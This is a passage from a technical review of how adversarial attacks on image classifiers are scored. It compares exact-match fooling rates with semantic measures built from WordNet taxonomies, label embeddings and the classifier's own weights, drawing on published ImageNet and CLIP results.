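With more computation, Carlini and Wagner's attack left the correct label higher in the ranking. The extra steps let it find a smaller change to the picture, and a smaller change disturbs the rest of the ranking less. It would be odd to call the attack with more steps weaker for this reason. Zhang and Wu aimed this attack at randomly chosen labels, so the top label could be unrelated to the picture even when the correct label ranked just below it.

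Zhang and Wu give a practical reason to care about the correct label's rank. If another program uses the classifier's top five answers, an attack that leaves the correct label in second place may do little damage, even if its success rate is 100%.

### Why untargeted attacks land nearby

The main objection to the argument from near misses is that the attacks were not designed to go any further. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the nearest boundary, so its result shows where that boundary is, but not whether the attacker could have reached "aeroplane".

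The same objection applies to the results of Ozbulak and colleagues, even though they aimed their attacks at random labels. While altering a picture to fool one network, they checked after every step whether the other six had changed their answers. For each network, they saved the example with the smallest change that fooled it. They therefore recorded each network's answer at about the moment it first went wrong, when the label most likely to replace the correct one is the runner-up.

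Attacks that keep going can also drift towards nearby labels. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, trace this to the formula that guides PGD and similar attacks. The last layer of a network holds a vector of weights w for each label, and compares it with a vector of features computed from the picture. Let p(j) be the probability that the network gives to label j. An untargeted attack usually tries to increase the loss, −log p(y), where y is the correct label. In the space of features, the loss rises fastest in this direction:

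Σ p(j) · (w(j) − w(y)), summed over every wrong label j

The attack moves the picture towards every wrong label, weighting each by its current probability. Hou and colleagues leave out w(y) in their version, but the weighting is the same. Suppose a network gives a husky picture 0.90 for "husky", 0.08 for another sled dog and 0.0001 for "aeroplane". The other sled dog then gets 800 times the weight of the aeroplane. As the attack moves the picture towards the other sled dog, that label's probability tends to rise, which increases its weight.

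Hou and colleagues saw the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with ten labels. After PGD attacks, more than 40% of the dog pictures were classified as cats, and more than 40% of the cat pictures as dogs. If every attack had succeeded and the wrong labels had been chosen at random, each wrong label would have received about 11% of the pictures.

### Could the attacker have gone further?

One reply to this objection is that distant labels may be harder to reach, which would make a near miss some evidence of the attacker's power. Zhang and Wu tested this by trying to make ResNet-50 rank five chosen labels as its top five, in a set order. They used word vectors to choose either the five labels most similar in meaning to the correct one or the five least similar. With 30 steps per trial, their extended version of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 80% of the images for the similar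 labels and 27.1% for the dissimilar ones. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded on every image in both cases, but the dissimilar labels needed an L2 change about 1.5 times as large.

The classifier's scores predicted attack difficulty better than word meaning did. Zhang and Wu's 30-step attack succeeded 93% of the time when it targeted the five wrong labels with the highest scores on the clean picture, but only 13.4% of the time when it targeted the five with the lowest. With 1,000 steps both rates were again 100%, but reaching the lowest-scoring labels required a change to the picture three times as large.

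These attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the change, but robustness tests normally set one. Zhang and Wu also ran attacks with an L∞ limit of about 16/255, aiming each at a single label. Ten steps of PGD reached the hardest of the labels they tried on each picture 57.1% of the time, and the easiest 99.6% of the time. MI-FGSM, with the same limit and number of steps, reached the hardest label 99.9% of the time, so PGD's lower rate doesn't show that many distant labels were out of reach.

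So for this network, an attacker who could produce some wrong label could nearly always produce whichever of the tested labels they wanted. The untargeted success rate barely overstated what the attacker could do, whichever wrong label the untargeted attack produced. This result may not carry over to classifiers trained to resist attacks or to the smaller limit of 4/255, since Zhang and Wu tested neither.

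More recent work also finds that aiming for a specific label makes an attack harder, but often not by much. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that targeted attacks usually end further from the original image than untargeted ones. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) treats the labels most similar to the correct one as the easiest targets and the least similar as the hardest.

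*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares targeted and untargeted attacks on pictures of seeds, pictures of food and pictures made by image generators. Each set had between 10 and 30 labels. Targeted attacks always needed a larger change, but the gap shrank as the pictures got bigger, and a targeted attack was practical for every pair of labels. The paper also proves that the relative gap vanishes for very large pictures, if each label keeps a fixed share of the space of possible pictures and no class is packed too densely into a small region. Its measurements suggest that real classes are packed too densely for the proof to apply, so the experiments are better evidence. However, the experiments mostly turned one seed into another or one dish into another, which is a milder test than turning a dog into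 an aeroplane.

The objection is weaker for transferred attacks, because an attacker who cannot see inside the second network has less control over its answer. Ozbulak's near misses may be close to the best that their attacks could do in that setting. But *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which prepares its attacks on CLIP, shows that newer methods can transfer a chosen label. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels, its attack forced the answer "bicycle" 93.6% of the time on average across seven networks. For "road" the average was only 40.5%, ranging from 14.6% on a ResNet to 93.1% on a vision transformer. This is probably because some labels depend on colours and other broad features that are hard to fake. How hard a distant label is to reach therefore depends on the label and the network, and counting the labels that untargeted attacks produced doesn't measure it.

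### Do near misses matter less?

The second premise, that near misses do less harm, is plausible when the examples are dog breeds and aeroplanes, but it may not hold for road signs. Mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is a near miss by most measures of meaning, since both are road signs, yet it could kill someone. Mopuri and colleagues contrast a confusion between two dog breeds with a failure to recognise a stop sign, and Ozbulak and colleagues make a similar comparison with road signs, but these comparisons change the task as well as the distance between the labels.

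*Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same kind of example. It studies attacks that use a misleading word to make a classifier give that word as its label. When the classifier gave a different wrong label instead, the researchers still counted the attack as a success, because any misclassification could be harmful in a critical system, as when a classifier mistakes one road sign for another.

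In some tasks, every possible error is close in meaning to the correct label. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) attacked CLIP with ten steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 4/255, which reduced its accuracy from 59.7% to 0% on ImageNet, from 65.4% to 0% on a set of 102 kinds of flower, and from 20.1% to 0% on a set of aircraft models. Any wrong answer on the flower set is another flower, but these errors still matter because someone who uses a flower classifier already knows that the picture shows a flower. On ImageNet, 0% accuracy could mean that CLIP labelled every dog as another breed or as an aeroplane.

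If the new label was among the classifier's top five for the clean image, that is even weaker evidence that the error is harmless. Those five labels are only the classifier's predictions, so some may be true of the picture while others might seem absurd to a person. Ozbulak and colleagues call many of their transfers "plausible misclassifications", but the 71.1% mixes true labels, look-alikes and unrelated labels. People would have to check the new labels against the pictures to separate them.

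### Success rates as a measure of harm

The third premise is about readers. Mopuri and colleagues worry that high fooling rates make classifiers look unsophisticated to other researchers and, more importantly, to policymakers. If a policymaker reads that an attack succeeds 90% of the time and imagines the classifier labelling dogs as aeroplanes, the rate has misled them.

Many researchers would object that the success rate is meant to measure robustness, not harm. A classifier is robust within some limit if no change within that limit alters its answer. A change that turns "husky" into "malamute" disproves robustness for that picture just as well as one that turns "husky" into "aeroplane". Mopuri and colleagues accept that, from the perspective of robustness, all changes of label should count equally. On this view, exact match does not overstate attack success, but it is a mistake to treat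 the rate as an estimate of harm.

This defence works for robust accuracy, but less well when researchers use success rates to compare the strength of attacks. DeepFool and PGD can both change nearly every label and so score about the same under exact match, even though DeepFool barely disturbs the network's ranking of labels and PGD overturns it. The defence also makes the robustness claim depend on the list of labels, since replacing all the breeds with "dog" would make the same network look more robust without making it more stable.

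Grading each result by the wrong label it produced would not make the success rate a good measure of harm either. An untargeted attack accepts whichever wrong label is easiest to reach, but an attacker who wants to cause damage would choose a label that causes it. If the classifier reads road signs, the attacker might want "stop" to be read as "speed limit", and would keep going if the first wrong label were harmless. The labels produced by untargeted attacks therefore predict harm only if real attackers don't care which error they cause. To estimate what a determined attacker could do, researchers have to run attacks that target harmful labels.

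## Distance between labels in a taxonomy

A graded score needs a number for every pair of labels. For ImageNet, researchers can use taxonomic distance, which is how far apart two labels are in WordNet's hierarchy. They don't have to judge the pairs one by one.

### Three measures on a small tree

Suppose a classifier has only four labels, "laptop", "cat", "husky" and "malamute", arranged like this:

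- object
  - laptop
  - animal
    - cat
    - dog
      - husky
      - malamute

The lowest common ancestor of two labels is the most specific category that contains both. For the husky and the malamute it is "dog", and for the husky and the laptop it is "object", the root of the tree. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) defines the height of a category as the number of steps down to the furthest label below it. The distance between two labels is then the height of their lowest common ancestor, which is the penalty the ImageNet competition once used.

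Path length is the number of steps from one label up to the common ancestor and down to the other label.

Wu-Palmer similarity uses depth, which is measured from the root downwards. If c is the lowest common ancestor of labels a and b, then:

similarity(a, b) = 2 · depth(c) / (depth(a) + depth(b))

A high value means the labels are close. Wu and Palmer devised the measure in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection* (1994) to help a program choose Chinese translations for English verbs such as "break". *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011) gives it in the form above.

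| Pair | Common ancestor | Height | Path length | Wu-Palmer, root at depth 0 | Wu-Palmer, root at depth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky, malamute | dog | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| husky, cat | animal | 2 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| husky, laptop | object | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| cat, laptop | object | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |

The table has two columns for Wu-Palmer similarity because authors count depth differently. *Description and Evaluation of Semantic Similarity Measures Approaches* (2013) counts the links between categories, so the root has a depth of 0. Wu and Palmer count the categories, which people usually take to mean that the root has a depth of 1.

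All three measures put the malamute closest to the husky and the laptop furthest away, but they disagree about the cat. By path length, the cat is as close to the laptop as to the husky, because this tree has no categories between "object" and "laptop". Height avoids that result, but adding a long branch of insects under "animal" would raise the height of "animal" and therefore increase the distance between the husky and the cat.

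An error of height 2 also isn't necessarily twice as bad as one of height 1. Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Better Mistakes* that the number of labels under a category grows exponentially with its height. They studied errors on unaltered pictures and found that a more elaborate measure, the Jiang-Conrath distance, made no meaningful difference to their results, so the choice of formula may matter less than the choice of tree.

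### A cut-off for similarity

Mopuri and colleagues turned Wu-Palmer similarity into a yes-or-no score called QI-Wup, short for "quantized inverse Wup similarity". It counts a changed label only if the new label's similarity to the old one falls below a cut-off T:

QI-Wup = (1/N) · Σ 1[similarity(f(x), f(x′)) < T]

An unchanged label has a similarity of 1, so it never counts. QI-Wup is equivalent to a table of penalties with 0 for every pair of similar labels and 1 for every other pair.

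With a cut-off of 0.7, changing "husky" to "malamute" in the small tree counts as an error if the root's depth is 0, but not if it is 1. The two conventions give closer scores in WordNet, which is much deeper, but anyone comparing two published scores should still check which convention each paper used.

Mopuri and colleagues computed QI-Wup at 0.7 for their seven attacks and four networks. The two attacks that add a single pattern of noise to every picture consistently did more semantic damage than the attacks tailored to each picture. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack generally did the least, despite their high fooling rates. Among the tailored attacks, the one that steps towards the least likely label did the most damage.

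PGD scored highest on every network when the measure was how far the original label fell in the ranking, and the universal patterns scored much lower. The order differs under this measure because PGD often replaces a label with a related one, while a universal pattern makes the network give many different pictures the same few labels.

To choose the cut-off, Mopuri and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair of ImageNet labels. They found that 95% of pairs fall below 0.7 and that similarities rise steeply beyond that point. Wu-Palmer values are generally high, with half of all pairs above 0.4, so a cut-off that looks strict still excuses few errors.

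On average, a cut-off at the 95th percentile excuses about 50 of the 999 wrong labels for each correct one, but the number varies widely between labels. Pairs of dog breeds make up 1.4% of all pairs of labels. If they all have similarities above 0.7, they account for more than a quarter of the excused pairs. An attack on a picture of a dog could then produce any of 119 wrong breeds without affecting the score, while an attack on a picture of an object with few relatives in WordNet could produce almost no wrong labels without affecting it. A percentile shows how unusual a similarity is among pairs of labels, which need not reflect how much harm an error does. Mopuri and colleagues accept that different uses of a classifier call for different cut-offs.

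The cut-off affects how attacks compare. When Mopuri and colleagues varied it for VGG-19, low cut-offs brought the scores close together, because few attacks caused confusion severe enough to count. Higher cut-offs revealed smaller differences. At a cut-off of 1, every changed ImageNet label counts, so QI-Wup equals the fooling rate.

The ranking of two attacks can therefore change with the cut-off. Suppose attack A changes 90 labels out of 100, always to a label with a similarity of 0.8 to the original, and attack B changes 50, always to a label with a similarity of 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.7, A scores 0 and B scores 0.5. At 0.9, A scores 0.9 and B still scores 0.5. Similarly, if a universal pattern has a lower fooling rate than DeepFool, DeepFool must overtake it at some cut-off between 0.7 and 1.

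A cut-off also treats a similarity of 0.69 as a full error and 0.71 as no error. Averaging 1 minus the similarity would avoid this jump, but half of all possible confusions would count as less than 0.6 of an error, including many between unrelated things.

### Sorting labels into groups

A simpler approach is to cut the tree into a few large groups and check whether an attack moves a picture from one group to another. Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020), in *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, used WordNet to divide ImageNet's labels into 11 groups, ranging from 59 kinds of bird to 172 devices. For each attack, they reported a label-level fooling rate and a semantic success rate, which is the share of pictures whose new label is in a different group. *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge* (2022) describes a similar rule by Ma and colleagues, who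 count an error only if the predicted label is outside the correct label's broader category.

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the attacks on 3,000 pictures, three for each label. The table gives a selection of their results for ResNet-50.

| Attack | How it works | Label changed | Label left its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | step across the nearest boundary | 98.3% | 35.8% |
| SparseFool | large changes to a few pixels | 99.0% | 39.0% |
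| ColorFool | new colours for parts of the picture | 91.7% | 40.0% |
| BIM | many small steps away from the original label | 100% | 40.5% |
| P-FGSM | many small steps towards a random label | 100% | 89.8% |
| LL-BIM | many small steps towards the least likely label | 100% | 96.9% |

If attacks produced wrong labels at random, 89.7% of the new labels would be in a different group from the original, given the sizes of the 11 groups. P-FGSM, which targets randomly chosen labels, almost exactly matches that rate. The four untargeted attacks at the top of the table change nearly every label, but most of the new labels are in the same group as the original.

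PGD pushes the original label much further down the ranking than DeepFool does. BIM is closely related to PGD, but its semantic rate is less than five points above DeepFool's.

Dog pictures account for only part of this. BIM made the classifier label 336 of the 390 dog pictures as another kind of dog, and DeepFool did so for 352. Without the dog pictures, BIM's semantic rate would still be only about 44%.

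The semantic rate depends on where the boundaries between groups lie. Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute much of the untargeted attacks' semantic success to confusions between devices and containers, two separate groups, though some objects could arguably belong to either. The dog group has 130 labels, as many as the canine group that Ozbulak and colleagues used, so it presumably includes wolves. Changing "husky" to "wolf" would then not count toward the semantic rate, even though it is the one error that sets off the sheep farmer's alarm.

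A corrected mistake can also count as damage in both rates, as in any fooling rate. ResNet-50 labelled 72.6% of the unaltered pictures correctly. BIM changed every label, and 8.2% of the attacked pictures ended up with the correct label. The attack therefore corrected about three in ten of the network's original mistakes.

### Averaging over errors or over all pictures

Researchers who keep the full range of distances have to decide how to average them. Bertinetto and colleagues measure the severity of a classifier's mistakes by averaging the height of the common ancestor over only the misclassified pictures. They found that well-known ImageNet networks had come to make far fewer errors over the years, but the remaining errors were about as severe by this measure as before.

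This average can improve when a classifier gets worse. Suppose a classifier makes ten errors on 100 pictures, each at distance 5. The average over errors is 5. If it then makes ten more errors at distance 1, the total distance rises from 50 to 60, but the average over errors falls to 60/20 = 3. The average over all 100 pictures rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The two averages have a simple relation:

average over all pictures = error rate · average over errors

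Bertinetto and colleagues report both, with conflicting results. They trained the same kind of network in several ways on 608 ImageNet labels arranged in a tree of height 13. Two of the methods use the tree during training to teach the network to avoid predicting labels far from the correct one.

| Training method | Error rate | Average over errors | Average over all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
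| hierarchical cross-entropy, strong setting | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| Barz and Denzler's method | 41.5% | 6.69 | 2.78 |

Ordinary training has the worst average over errors and the best average over all pictures.

Karthik and colleagues counted the errors at each height and found that the methods with the lowest average severity over errors made about as many severe errors as ordinary training, plus many additional mild ones that pulled the average down. When they averaged over all pictures instead, none of the earlier methods was significantly better than ordinary training. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) likewise found that some methods had a lower average over errors than its own method but made many more errors at every height.

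Bertinetto and colleagues found that the average over all pictures rises and falls almost exactly with the error rate, so it may add little to a plain count of errors. The number of errors at each height is more informative than either average, because it shows whether a change in the average comes from severe errors or mild ones.

The same choice arises when attacks cause the errors. In *A Hierarchical Assessment of Adversarial Severity*, Jeanneret, Pérez and Arbelaez (2021) report robust accuracy together with the average over errors, for attacks that include some built on the taxonomy. Their pictures show 1,010 kinds of living thing, arranged in a biological tree. For one network trained to resist attacks, 50 steps of PGD reduced accuracy from 31.4% to 12.3%, while the average over errors went from 3.21 to 3.20. The attack made errors much more common without making the average error more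 severe. The average over all pictures, calculated from the same figures, rises from 2.20 to 2.81 because it also reflects how common errors are.

Averaging only over errors can also make a weak attack look strong. An attack that changes the label of one picture in 100, from husky to aeroplane, would have a higher average distance than one that changes 90 from husky to cat.

### Where the tree misleads

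Many pairs of labels are the same distance apart. In the tree of 608 labels, each label has 607 possible wrong answers but at most 13 possible heights, so on average at least 46 wrong answers share each height. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* reports that repeated values are especially common among distant labels. If a researcher attacks each picture with the label furthest from the correct one, the choice of label may depend on how the sorting program breaks ties.

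The tree is also more detailed in some places than others. A dictionary may have several categories between "animal" and "husky" but few between "object" and some household item, as in the small tree above. Path length and Wu-Palmer similarity therefore partly measure how thoroughly people have subdivided a subject. Karthik and colleagues note that work on these distances has treated every link in the tree as equally important, and suggest learning a separate weight for each one.

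WordNet isn't strictly a tree, because a category can have more than one parent. Bertinetto and colleagues had to alter its structure slightly before using it. Researchers who alter it differently could get different distances from the same version of WordNet.

ImageNet's labels are already WordNet entries, but for other datasets, someone must first match each label to an entry. A label such as "crane" could mean the bird or the machine. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing* describes this matching as slow and prone to error, particularly for long lists of labels.

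A more basic problem is that things that look alike can be far apart in the tree. Mopuri and colleagues give two examples in which DeepFool changed the label to one with a low Wu-Palmer similarity to the original. The similarity was 0.35 in the first example and 0.46 in the second, which is again the pair "brain coral" and "jackfruit". Both changes count as severe errors under QI-Wup, although the attack only swapped the network's top two predictions.

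Two labels that are far apart in a taxonomy may both be true of the same picture. Mopuri and colleagues found that the network easily confuses "eggnog" with "mixing bowl", since almost every picture of eggnog shows it in something like a bowl. Any sensible taxonomy would put a drink and a container in different branches, so a taxonomic score would treat a change from one label to the other as serious. But a person might accept either label for some of the pictures.

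Distance in WordNet also does not reflect how much harm an error causes. Bertinetto and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. Yet WordNet puts both people and trees under "organism", while a lamppost is an "artifact". Mistaking a person for a tree therefore counts as the smaller error when errors are measured by the height of the common ancestor. A car maker would need a different taxonomy or a handwritten table of penalties for each error.

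### What speaks for a taxonomy

WordNet is public and describes the meanings of words without reference to any particular classifier. Anyone who uses the same version and the same formula gets the same distances, so researchers can use them to compare several classifiers. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing* points out that similarities taken from a network's own weights differ from one network to the next, so they can't serve as a common standard. If each network's errors were scored with its own distances, a network that represents unlike things as similar could have serious errors scored as mild.

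The distances are also somewhat related to how classifiers behave. The same paper used Wu-Palmer similarity to choose targets for five attacks on three networks. On average, the attacks produced the target label 55.6% of the time when it was the label most similar to the correct one, and 43.8% of the time when it was the least similar.

Bertinetto and colleagues also tested the connection by shuffling the categories in their trees and training networks to respect the shuffled trees. These networks made much larger errors, measured on the shuffled trees, than networks trained and measured on the real ones. A network apparently can't learn to keep its errors within groups of things that look nothing alike. So although nobody designed the real trees to reflect visual resemblance, they must do so to some extent.

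A taxonomy is independent of a classifier only if it wasn't used to train that classifier. If training rewards a network for making errors that are close to the correct label in WordNet, a low taxonomic score partly shows how well the network has learned WordNet. A fair comparison would then need distances from a source that wasn't used in training.

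## Distance between label embeddings

A label embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a label. Researchers can compute one for any label without matching it to a WordNet entry, and two pairs of labels are rarely the same distance apart. But the distances depend on which model produced the vectors and often on how the labels are worded.

### From vectors to penalties

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products and divides the sum by the two lengths:

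cosine(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

The cosine of two label embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The simplest penalty is 1 minus the cosine.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. The invented ones below have two, and all have a length of 5.

| Label | Vector | Cosine with "husky" | Penalty |
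|---|---|---|---|
| husky | (4, 3) | 1 | 0 |
| malamute | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| cat | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| laptop | (3, −4) | 0 | 1 |

For the malamute, the calculation is (4 · 3 + 3 · 4) / (5 · 5) = 24/25 = 0.96.

When a cosine is negative, the penalty is above 1, so a scale from 0 to 1 requires capping or rescaling the penalties. The penalty is also the same in both directions. Mistaking a husky for a wolf receives the same penalty as mistaking a wolf for a husky, although a missed wolf would do more harm to a sheep farmer than a false alarm.

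### Three sources of vectors

Text models learn from writing alone. BERT, a language model from 2018, learned by filling in missing words, and TinyLlama, a small model from 2024, learned by predicting the next word. Both can turn a label such as "school bus" into a vector. Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors.

Researchers can embed a label name with the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with their captions. Because training pulled each caption's vector towards its picture's vector, the label's vector also contains some information about what the labelled thing looks like.

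The third source is the attacked classifier itself. If w(j) is the weight vector for label j in its last layer and h is the picture's feature vector, the logit for label j is w(j) · h, plus a constant in most networks. Mopuri and colleagues treat w(j) as the network's template for the label, because features that point in the same direction as w(j) produce a high logit. The similarity of two labels is the cosine between their templates. They call this visual similarity, since the network learned its labels only from pictures. They preferred it to human judgements because people would have to compare so many classes, each with pictures that vary widely.

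Some models have no layer of label weights. For these, *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (Filus and Żarski, 2025) averages the features of many pictures from each class. This takes more computation and makes the result depend on the pictures chosen.

### QI-Vis

Mopuri and colleagues turned the similarity of weights into a yes-or-no score, QI-Vis, in the same way that they built QI-Wup from Wu-Palmer similarity:

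QI-Vis = (1/N) · Σ 1[cosine(w(f(x)), w(f(x′))) < 0.1]

A changed label counts only if its weights have a cosine similarity below 0.1 with those of the original label. Like the 0.7 cut-off for QI-Wup, this is the 95th percentile across all pairs of labels. In GoogLeNet, the cosine similarities range from about −0.25 to 1, and nearly all are close to the bottom of that range.

The universal noise patterns scored higher on this measure than most attacks tailored to a single picture, as they did on QI-Wup. The attack that steps towards the least likely label also scored high. FGSM and PGD caused much more visual confusion than DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

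The two scores differ on pairs that look alike but mean different things. "Brain coral" and "jackfruit" have a weight similarity of 0.23 in GoogLeNet, so QI-Vis does not count a swap that QI-Wup counts in full. Nor does it count a change from "yurt" to "alp" (0.137), a tent and a mountain that have similar outlines and appear against similar landscapes. The low QI-Vis score makes sense as a way to explain why the network went wrong, but someone who needs to know whether the picture shows a tent or a mountain still gets a wrong answer.

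The scores also differ on which network the attacks harm most. Of the four networks, ResNet-152 had the lowest QI-Wup and the highest QI-Vis, while GoogLeNet had the lowest QI-Vis. The choice of cut-off may partly explain this. Mopuri and colleagues took 0.1 from GoogLeNet's similarities and applied it to all four networks. If the similarities in ResNet-152 are generally lower, the same cut-off discounts fewer of its errors.

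Mopuri and colleagues defend the comparison by pointing out that the four networks nearly agree on how similar each pair of labels is, with an average variance of 0.0006. The corresponding standard deviation is about 0.024, which is small on a scale that reaches 1 but is about a quarter of the 0.1 cut-off. A pair could easily have a similarity of 0.09 in one network and 0.11 in another. Most pairs also have similarities near zero, so the average variance could be low even if the networks disagree about the few pairs similar enough to be excused.

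### The Dissimilarity Metric

Ranks avoid the need for a cut-off. Filus and Domańska introduced the Dissimilarity Metric in 2023, and Filus and Żarski set out its steps:

1. For each correct label, sort all the labels by the similarity of their weights, with the correct label itself at rank 0.
2. For each attacked picture, look up the rank of the label that the classifier now gives.
3. Average these ranks and divide by the number of labels minus 1.

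If C is the number of labels, then:

Dissimilarity Metric = (1/N) · Σ rank(y, f(x′)) / (C − 1)

On ImageNet, a picture scores 0 if it keeps its correct label, 1/999 (about 0.001) if it gets the nearest wrong label, and 1 if it gets the farthest. Wrong labels picked at random would average 0.5. An attack that gave every picture its nearest wrong label would reduce accuracy to 0% but have a Dissimilarity Metric of about 0.001.

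Ranks put all networks on the same scale, whatever the range of their similarities, but they discard the size of the gaps between those similarities. Suppose the 119 labels nearest to "husky" are the other dog breeds. Confusing a husky with the hundredth-nearest breed scores 0.1. If another object has only five closely related labels, its tenth-nearest label is already unrelated, yet confusing the object with that label scores 0.01. The milder error therefore gets ten times the penalty.

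### When a classifier supplies its own yardstick

A penalty taken from the classifier's own weights is circular, because it can excuse the very confusions that the network has wrongly learned.

The arithmetic of the last layer shows how close the connection is. Leaving out the constants, the correct label y beats label j by this margin:

(w(y) − w(j)) · h

If the two weight vectors are nearly identical, the margin is small for every picture, and a slight change to the picture can reverse it. The score therefore gives its smallest penalties to the confusions that are easiest to cause. That may be reasonable for two breeds of sled dog, but it can also give a better score to a network that learned a worse representation. Suppose one network gives "husky" and "laptop" weights with a cosine of 0.3 because many of its training pictures showed dogs lying beside laptops, while a second network gives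 them a cosine of 0. If an attack makes both networks label the same ten huskies "laptop", QI-Vis is 0 for the first network and 1, the worse score, for the second.

Experiments on unaltered pictures confirm that networks mostly confuse classes with similar weights. Filus and Żarski trained six networks on 100 ImageNet classes and compared their errors with their weights throughout training. The pattern appeared early and was still there at the end. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) drew two graphs for each network, one linking classes with similar weights and the other linking classes that the network often confuses. When the links match, they argue, researchers can infer a network's typical errors from its weights without testing it on pictures. This is useful for finding faults in a network, but it also means that the weights can't provide an independent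 measure of how bad those errors are.

Some labels come out as similar because their objects appear in the same surroundings. Filus and Żarski studied networks that detect objects in everyday street and household scenes, and found that the weights group "fire hydrant" and "road sign" with vehicles. If an attack made such a network mistake a road sign for a car, a score based on the network's weights could count this as a small error.

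Circularity does less harm when a researcher compares several attacks on one network, since the same table scores all of them. The scores show how far each attack moved the network's answers by the network's own measure. Comparisons between networks need vectors from an outside source, such as BERT or CLIP. CLIP is not an outside source when it is the classifier under attack. In zero-shot use, its label embeddings do the job of an ordinary classifier's weights, so scoring attacks on CLIP with them is circular.

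### Near and far targets

Filus and Cruz-Duarte compared outside sources directly in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*. They wanted to choose labels for targeted attacks without depending on the network or the picture. For each ImageNet label, they found the most similar and least similar other label according to BERT, TinyLlama, CLIP and Wu-Palmer similarity in WordNet. They used the same table of near and far targets for every network.

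The networks were EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, all several years old by then. The five attacks were PGD, FGSM, Carlini-Wagner, MIM and SPSA. MIM, also known as MI-FGSM, is the version of PGD with momentum. SPSA uses only the network's outputs to estimate the best direction.

Targeted success is the share of pictures that end up with the chosen target t:

targeted success = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′) = t]

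The formula printed in the paper has "≠" instead of "=", which would make it a failure rate, but the results make sense only with "=". Each number in the next table is an average over the 15 combinations of network and attack.

| Source of targets | Targeted success, near | Targeted success, far | Fooling rate, near | Fooling rate, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 55.6% | 43.8% | 83.4% | 79.7% |
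| CLIP | 55.3% | 39.2% | 83.0% | 77.5% |
| BERT | 47.7% | 40.7% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| TinyLlama | 45.9% | 39.9% | 79.6% | 77.9% |

Near targets were easier to reach whichever source was used to choose them. The gap was widest for CLIP, at about 16 percentage points, and narrowest for TinyLlama, at about 6. Fooling rates differed much less, by 1.7 to 5.6 points.

These averages combine very different attacks. The next table shows the results for the targets that CLIP chose. Each result is an average over the three networks, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

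| Attack | Targeted success, near | Targeted success, far | Fooling rate, near | Fooling rate, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 34% | 4% | 33% | 4% |
| FGSM | 19% | under 1% | 90% | 91% |
| SPSA | 26% | under 1% | 94% | 93% |
| MIM | 98% | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

FGSM and SPSA are the clearest examples of what exact match misses. On average they changed between 90% and 94% of the labels, whether the target was near or far, but they reached only about a quarter or a fifth of the near targets and almost none of the far ones. When they missed, the picture usually received another wrong label, which counts as a success under the fooling rate. Only the Carlini-Wagner attack had clearly different fooling rates for near and far targets, because it mostly either reached its target or left the label unchanged. It accounts for the whole gap between CLIP's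 two average fooling rates.

The choice of target made no difference for PGD. Semantic distance therefore predicts how hard a label is to reach when the attack is weak, but is of little use for predicting what a strong attacker can do to these three networks, none of which was specially trained to resist attacks.

### How far the labels moved

Filus and Cruz-Duarte also computed the Dissimilarity Metric, using each attacked network's own weights. Here too the averages cover all 15 combinations.

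| Source of targets | Average, near | Average, far | Highest of the 15, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 0.120 | 0.292 | 0.490 |
| CLIP | 0.125 | 0.312 | 0.566 |
| BERT | 0.188 | 0.297 | 0.530 |
| TinyLlama | 0.216 | 0.303 | 0.533 |

A near target should give a low value, ideally about 0.001, and a far target should give a high one. The paper's table highlights some of the least desirable values as the best, apparently because its caption follows the one for success rates. Filus and Cruz-Duarte conclude that WordNet and CLIP are better at finding close labels, while BERT, TinyLlama and CLIP are better than WordNet at finding distant ones.

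The evidence for close labels is fairly strong, since the near averages for BERT and TinyLlama are at least 50% higher than those for CLIP and WordNet. The evidence for distant labels is weak, since the far averages differ by at most 0.02, while the values in each average have a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.21.

In the last column, random wrong labels would average 0.5, and no combination of network and attack scored above 0.566. PGD reached nearly every far target, so its value is close to the average rank of the targets. The label that CLIP rates as least similar to the correct one is therefore only slightly farther away, by the network's own weights, than a random label, and the least similar label in WordNet is no farther than a random one. These sources seem to identify closely related labels well but to give little information about which of two unrelated labels is more distant.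 A test with random targets would have shown this directly, but the paper doesn't report one.

Filus and Cruz-Duarte propose a check that doesn't require running an attack. They looked up the rank of each source's near and far targets in each network's weights and averaged over all 1,000 labels. The sources came out in much the same order as after the attacks, so the check gives a quick indication of how well a source matches a network.

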